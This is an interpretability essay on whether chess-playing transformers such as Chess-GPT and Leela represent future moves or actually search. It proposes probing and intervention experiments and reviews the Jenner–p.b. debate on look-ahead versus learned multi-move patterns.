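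Attention also needs a different test in Chess-GPT. L12H12 carries information from the follow-up's square, but Chess-GPT can attend only to characters already in the record, and the follow-up hasn't been written yet. The model would have to connect the two moves within the vector at the full stop, probably in its feed-forward networks, or use information it had stored earlier. One could test for stored information by blocking attention to individual earlier characters, such as those of the last move by the piece that makes the follow-up.

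The logit lens also gives less information about Chess-GPT than about Leela. In Leela, it gives a probability for every move after each layer. In Chess-GPT, at the full stop before a move, it gives probabilities only for the move's first character. Ranking whole moves at one layer requires writing out each legal move and multiplying the probabilities of its characters. Models with one token per move avoid this, but the one described earlier, PAWN-Large, learned from random games, which contain no plans.

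Choosing positions would also be harder, because Chess-GPT solves fewer difficult puzzles than Leela. The 8-layer model could serve as the weak network and the 16-layer model as the strong one, but they are fairly close in strength. The filter would therefore probably leave few positions, and these would involve simpler tactics than the positions chosen for Leela.

### Strong play and imitation

Looking ahead also helps the two kinds of model in different ways. Leela's training targets came from searches by an earlier version of the engine. A search selects a move based on what can happen many plies later, so representing later moves directly helps Leela match it. Chess-GPT's targets are the moves of ordinary Lichess players. Looking ahead helps predict these moves only as far as the players themselves looked ahead, and the model also has to predict their mistakes.

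Leela also has more layers available for the task. It receives the board as input, and the square of the follow-up move matters most around layers 10 and 11. Chess-GPT has only two or four layers left after the one where its board representation is clearest, though it might start computing tactics before the board is complete or reuse results from earlier characters. Finding nothing in the 8-layer model would therefore be weak evidence about deeper models.

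Maia-3 could help separate the effects of these differences, because it has a vector for each square, like Leela, but learns to imitate people, like Chess-GPT. If the tests of Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in a large version of Maia-3, learning to imitate people would be enough to produce it in a network that receives the board. Training a copy of Chess-GPT on games between strong engines would provide the opposite comparison, since it would change the quality of the moves but keep the text format. If follow-ups were readable and influential in that copy but not in the original, the likely reason would be the players in the training data.

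## Would a representation of future moves show that the model searches?

A representation of future moves would not by itself show that a model searches. If a probe could read White's follow-up from Chess-GPT's activations, and editing the representation of that follow-up changed the present move, the model would be looking ahead. But it might still consider only one line, or have learned the whole line as a familiar pattern. People who accept the same experiments on Leela disagree about whether they show search, and their disagreement helps identify what further evidence a study of Chess-GPT would need.

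### From a readable move to a search

Take the position before `10.a3` again, and suppose White is choosing between a3, which prepares b4, and e4, which clears the way for a bishop to reach e3. The conclusion that a model searches rests on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence in this position | Method |
|---|---|---|
| The future move is readable | A probe predicts b4 better than the board, the coming move and the other baselines allow | Probe |
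| The model uses it | Replacing b4 in the activations makes a3 less likely | Intervention |
| It depends on the candidate move | The model links b4 to a3, and Be3 to e4 | Probe for the links, intervention for their effect |
| The model compares several lines by where they lead | Making the position after b4 look bad shifts probability from a3 to e4 | Intervention |
| The procedure is general | The model handles kinds of tactic that its training games lacked | Behavioural test |

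The Leela experiments support the first two claims, at least in difficult puzzles. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (Filan, 2024), Jenner, who led that research, described two algorithms that would fit the results. The network might start from an attractive later move, such as a checkmate, and choose a present move that prepares it. Or it might work out good follow-ups to each candidate move and use them to evaluate that move. Only the second algorithm requires the third claim to be true.

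A probe can test the third claim if it also covers moves that the model doesn't play. One could add a3 to one copy of the transcript and e4 to another, let Chess-GPT continue both, and record the move it plays next in each. The probe would receive the activation vector from before either move was added, along with one of the two moves, and should predict the continuation that followed that move. It would have to do so more accurately than a probe that receives the board position and the same move.

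Jenner and colleagues use the fourth claim to distinguish search from look-ahead. A network could look ahead without searching by examining one promising line and, if it turned out badly, playing a safe move it had not examined.

The hard part of search is making each candidate move's score depend on how good the position at the end of its line is. The softmax at the output already ranks the candidates, whatever their scores are based on. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Leela's attention head L12H12 seems to carry information separately for each of two lines, with no links between them. This is compatible with search, since a chess engine can also evaluate lines separately before it picks the best.

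Jenner told Filan about an unpublished test of the fourth claim, on a few positions where either of two first moves leads to checkmate. Disrupting one move left Leela's evaluation high, but disrupting both lowered it by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner took this as a sign that either mate is enough for the network to give a high evaluation, as it would be for a search that keeps the best line.

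The result could also arise without any comparison, because a probability can't rise above 1. Suppose each mate separately adds 3 to the log odds of winning:

| | Log odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Both mates intact | 6 | 99.8% |
| One disrupted | 3 | 95.3% |
| Both disrupted | 0 | 50% |

The first disruption lowers the evaluation by 4.5 percentage points and the second lowers it by 45, but the two effects add up in log odds. A larger version of this test should therefore measure the evaluation in log odds.

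Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, provide evidence that Leela doesn't always choose moves by evaluating the positions they lead to. They studied "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer finds the solution but the final output is a different move. They had Leela evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move it had chosen, and it rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of the puzzles. A one-ply search using the network's own evaluation would have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. The sample contains only mistakes, so it doesn't show how often Leela goes against its own evaluation in general. But it shows that a network can represent a winning line, and be influenced by it, without choosing its move as a search would.

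### Patterns several moves long

p.b., a chess player who writes under those initials on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that even the word look-ahead may be too strong for Leela. In the discussion under Jenner and colleagues' post about their results, p.b. suggests that the network has learned to recognise patterns that span several moves.

p.b.'s example is the puzzle described earlier, in which the sacrifice Ng6 lets White's rook give mate on h4. A network might first learn that Ng6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook can reach the h column. It would then learn the exceptions. The tactic fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. Such a network needs information about h4 to decide whether the pattern applies. Patching that square would therefore damage its choice,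 just as it does in Leela.

The two explanations give different predictions for an exception that never appeared in training. If no training game contained the bishop's block, a network that relies on the pattern would still play Ng6 with a bishop on d2, while a network that follows the line would find the block by combining what it learned about bishops and about checks.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network that has seen a bishop block a rook's mate on h4 might apply this only to h4, or extend it to the whole column, to any mate by a rook, to mates by a bishop, or even to a trapped queen. Jenner guessed that Leela was somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads are active in many kinds of position. Jenner later described the ends of the range as a table that lists a move for every position and a brute-force search with no rules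 of thumb. p.b. expected a point along the range where a general procedure makes much of the stored knowledge unnecessary. Jenner found this unclear, but would probably also place Leela below such a point.

Much of this dispute is about what to call the mechanism. A network that plays Ng6 because of a pattern that includes the rook's arrival on h4 is looking ahead without searching. But the two sides make different predictions about how far the mechanism extends to new cases, which an experiment can test.

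p.b. proposed one as a thought experiment. Train a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, but remove one tactical theme from the mate examples only. The network would still know the right moves. If it follows them and assesses the final position, it should also predict the mate. p.b. expected it to fail. Jenner thought it would succeed for a very narrow theme and was less sure about a broad one, such as all mates along the king's home row.

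Chess-GPT is well suited to a similar test because retraining it takes little compute. A copy could be trained without any games in which a bishop blocks a rook's check on the h column, then tested on pairs of positions with and without the bishop on d2. Later copies could be trained without games containing bishop blocks on any column, and then without blocks by any piece. The point at which the model fails to account for the block would show how general its mechanism is. Chess-GPT may not find a sacrifice like Ng6, so the test would need simpler tactics that the original model plays reliably.

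### A test on composed puzzles

p.b. also tested Leela directly, using the network's estimate of the chance of winning. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, that estimate should be close to 100%. If it only recognises that such moves often work, the estimate could stay low.

The puzzles came from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Composers usually design such problems to have surprising solutions, and the positions don't look like those of normal games. p.b. collected 193,704 problems and kept the 54,424 that followed normal rules and had solutions that Stockfish confirmed. In many of these, White is already winning and only has to find the fastest mate, which Leela isn't trained to do. p.b. kept only the 1,895 with a single winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves.

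Leela's first choice was correct in slightly more than half of the 1,895 puzzles. p.b. drew attention to three further results:

- Leela solved deeper mates no less often than shallow ones, and overall somewhat more often.
- Its average estimate of the chance of winning was about 40% when it found the first move of a mate, however deep the mate was, and about 30% when it didn't.
- Even in solved puzzles, the estimate fell to about zero when White was far behind in material.

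The result on depth is less informative than it looks. A mate in n moves takes 2n − 1 plies, so if Leela looks ahead at most seven plies, it could follow a mate in four to the end but not a mate in five, and its success rate should drop for longer mates. But p.b. points out that shorter problems probably have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer moves to work with. This could hide such a drop.

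The estimates of the chance of winning are better evidence. Suppose Leela gives 95% when it has found the mate and 30% when it hasn't. The share s of solved puzzles in which it found the mate is then

0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.40, so s ≈ 0.15

The true share is lower if the solved puzzles also looked more promising for other reasons. It could be higher if finding the mate raises the estimate by less. This is possible because White's material deficit may lower the estimate even when the choice of move depends on the mating line.

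Jenner objected that the puzzles were too hard, and that Leela might often find the first move because it looks natural, without detecting why it works. Jenner and colleagues had used their weak network to filter out such cases. Jenner predicted that on p.b.'s puzzles the weak network would give the right first move a substantial probability, Leela would be less confident and would often miss later moves after getting the first one right, and the patching effects would be smaller. Jenner offered to check these predictions if p.b. shared the puzzles.

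p.b. had considered using a weaker network as a filter, but expected critics to say that this would select puzzles that transformers are bad at. p.b. also conceded that the results fit a mixture in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. Clear proof that Leela doesn't calculate would require control over its training data or much better tools for interpreting it. Still, p.b. thought the test ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength at solving puzzles. Jenner disagreed with "ruled out", but found it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of that strength.

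The two sets of results are compatible. Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely, while p.b.'s positions may be too hard for Leela. p.b.'s test is good evidence that Leela often finds the first move of a mate without finding the mate, but it can't show that the network never looks ahead.

### Positions unlike the training data

A high score on ordinary puzzles does little to support the fifth claim. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter character-level model the same size as the smaller Chess-GPT. KinGPT reads a written description of the position and outputs one move. The version trained on 13.3 million Lichess puzzles solved 71.9% of a set of unseen mate puzzles, while one trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish solved 2.1%. Tang attributes high scores like the first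 largely to pattern matching.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of training data, because the first version was trained on 244 times as many positions. The second version made legal moves in only 28.3% of the test positions, so it had barely learned the rules. But the result shows that a very small network can solve most mate puzzles after training on enough of them. We therefore can't tell from puzzle scores alone whether a network searches or relies on a large stock of patterns.

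A stricter test removes a whole class of positions from training. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a board-input network of 270 million parameters without any positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those where White has three queens or one side has two bishops on same-coloured squares. The network completely solved 54.7% of puzzles from the excluded class and 58.8% of ordinary ones. Its tactical knowledge thus carried over well, though an extra queen moves like any other queen and may often have little to do with the solution.

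In more extreme positions, where White had 2 to 4 rooks and up to 15 knights, 90.2% of the network's moves were legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. The second figure may understate the network's skill, because White probably had many winning moves there. Even so, the network was much better at making legal moves than good ones in these unfamiliar positions.

General-purpose language models show a similar weakness. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that the legality and quality of their moves dropped steeply as positions became less familiar. The paper notes that the less familiar positions tended to be tactically harder, which could explain part of the drop.

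Chess-GPT plays much worse after 20 random moves, but this isn't a fair test of whether it searches, because the random moves also lead it to predict weaker play. A fair test would use unfamiliar positions that don't suggest weak players, or add the skill vector both in normal games and after random moves.

### Can a move predictor plan?

p.b. holds a similar view of transcript-trained models. In an exchange with Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, p.b. argued that GPT models trained on chess moves select them by intuition. The step they lack, in p.b.'s view, is calculating ahead to find deeper reasons for or against a move. p.b. was working on an analysis to demonstrate this, but found it hard to separate intuition from calculation in a way that would convince everyone.

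Gwern replied that such models must plan to some degree, because a network can learn during training to produce the results of planning in a single pass. Gwern also cited Andy Jones's work on board games, which found a smooth trade-off between training a network for longer and letting it search more during play. However, Gwern predicted that p.b. would find nothing, either because the models were too small to show clear signs of planning or because the methods were too weak to detect them.

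Gwern's argument makes it plausible that Chess-GPT benefits from planning, since its training games contain moves that people chose by calculating. But a network could learn to predict those moves without doing any planning. For example, it could learn when people play a3 without representing the b4 that they had worked out, which would be what p.b. calls pattern recognition. The smooth trade-off shows that training can substitute for search, but it doesn't show what the trained network computes.

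The warning about false negatives is sound, because the probes for legal destinations missed information that Chess-GPT must have, and a probe could easily miss a later move as well. But the possibility of false negatives also makes Gwern's position hard to refute, since any failure to find planning could be due to the model's size or the method. Failing to find planning in a larger model, with methods that had already detected later moves in another transcript-trained model, would be stronger evidence for p.b.'s view.

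Jenner told Filan that it would be interesting to look for planning in models trained on game transcripts, but he was less confident of finding it there than in Leela. These models have to work out the board position themselves, and they tend to play much worse than Leela.

### How many layers are left for looking ahead?

The number of layers limits how much Chess-GPT can compute at each character. At the point where Karvonen's probes read the board best, the smaller model has two layers left and the larger one has four. If the models started working out a line only after this point, at one ply per layer, the smaller one would reach the opponent's reply. The larger one would reach one ply past the player's follow-up, but would have no layers left to use the result to choose a character. If each ply took two layers, one to choose a move and one to update the board, neither model would reach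 the follow-up.

Even these estimates may be too high, because Leela uses the follow-up mainly in its later layers, although it receives the board at the start. But the puzzles given to Leela are harder than those Chess-GPT could solve, and Leela's early layers may be doing other work.

Chess-GPT could avoid part of this limit by starting to choose a move before its representation of the board is complete. A tactic often depends on only a few squares, and the model may represent their contents early. Karvonen's edits to the smaller model worked best at layer 5, so the later layers were already using the board representation before it was most readable. That leaves at least three layers for choosing a move.

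The model can also spread work over earlier characters. It computes a separate vector for each of the ten characters from the full stop in `10.` to the one in `11.`. It might examine different candidate moves at different characters, much as the small transformer in Wu and colleagues' experiment computed one sine at each step.

Earlier characters let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't allow longer chains of computation. An attention head in layer 7 can read only what the vectors at earlier characters contained after layer 6, so a result that first appears in layer 7 at one character can't be used at the next character before layer 8. However long the game record is, no chain of computation leading to an output can have more steps than the model has layers, unless it passes through characters the model has already written. For example, once the model has written N for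 a knight move, it can use all its layers again to compute where the knight should go.

In the discussion of Jenner and colleagues' post, Gwern suggested that a network could search several short lines in parallel instead of one long line. Gwern also noted that DeepMind's searchless chess networks seemed to stop improving with extra layers at about eight layers, which might mean that transformers have difficulty learning to look further ahead.

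Research on a simpler task also suggests that having enough layers isn't sufficient for a transformer to learn to plan ahead. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how many steps transformers can learn to plan in a single pass on a graph-search task. GPT-4o planned only two steps further than a small transformer with eight layers and one attention head, and adding layers or heads did not remove the limit. GPT-5.4, given only a few examples, reached seven steps. But according to the paper, small transformers can learn to plan much further when their training includes both shallow and deep problems, which lets them build up the method gradually. Chess games contain tactics of many lengths, so this limit may not apply to Chess-GPT.

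The layer counts make it unlikely that Chess-GPT completes its representation of the board and then works through a long line one move at a time. It could still represent a follow-up move, and perhaps compare a few short lines in parallel. The layer counts also fit p.b.'s explanation, because recognising a stored pattern takes fewer consecutive steps than following a line. If a probe found follow-up moves in the 8-layer model, a learned pattern would therefore be a more likely explanation than search, unless the model also handled tactics that were missing from its training games.
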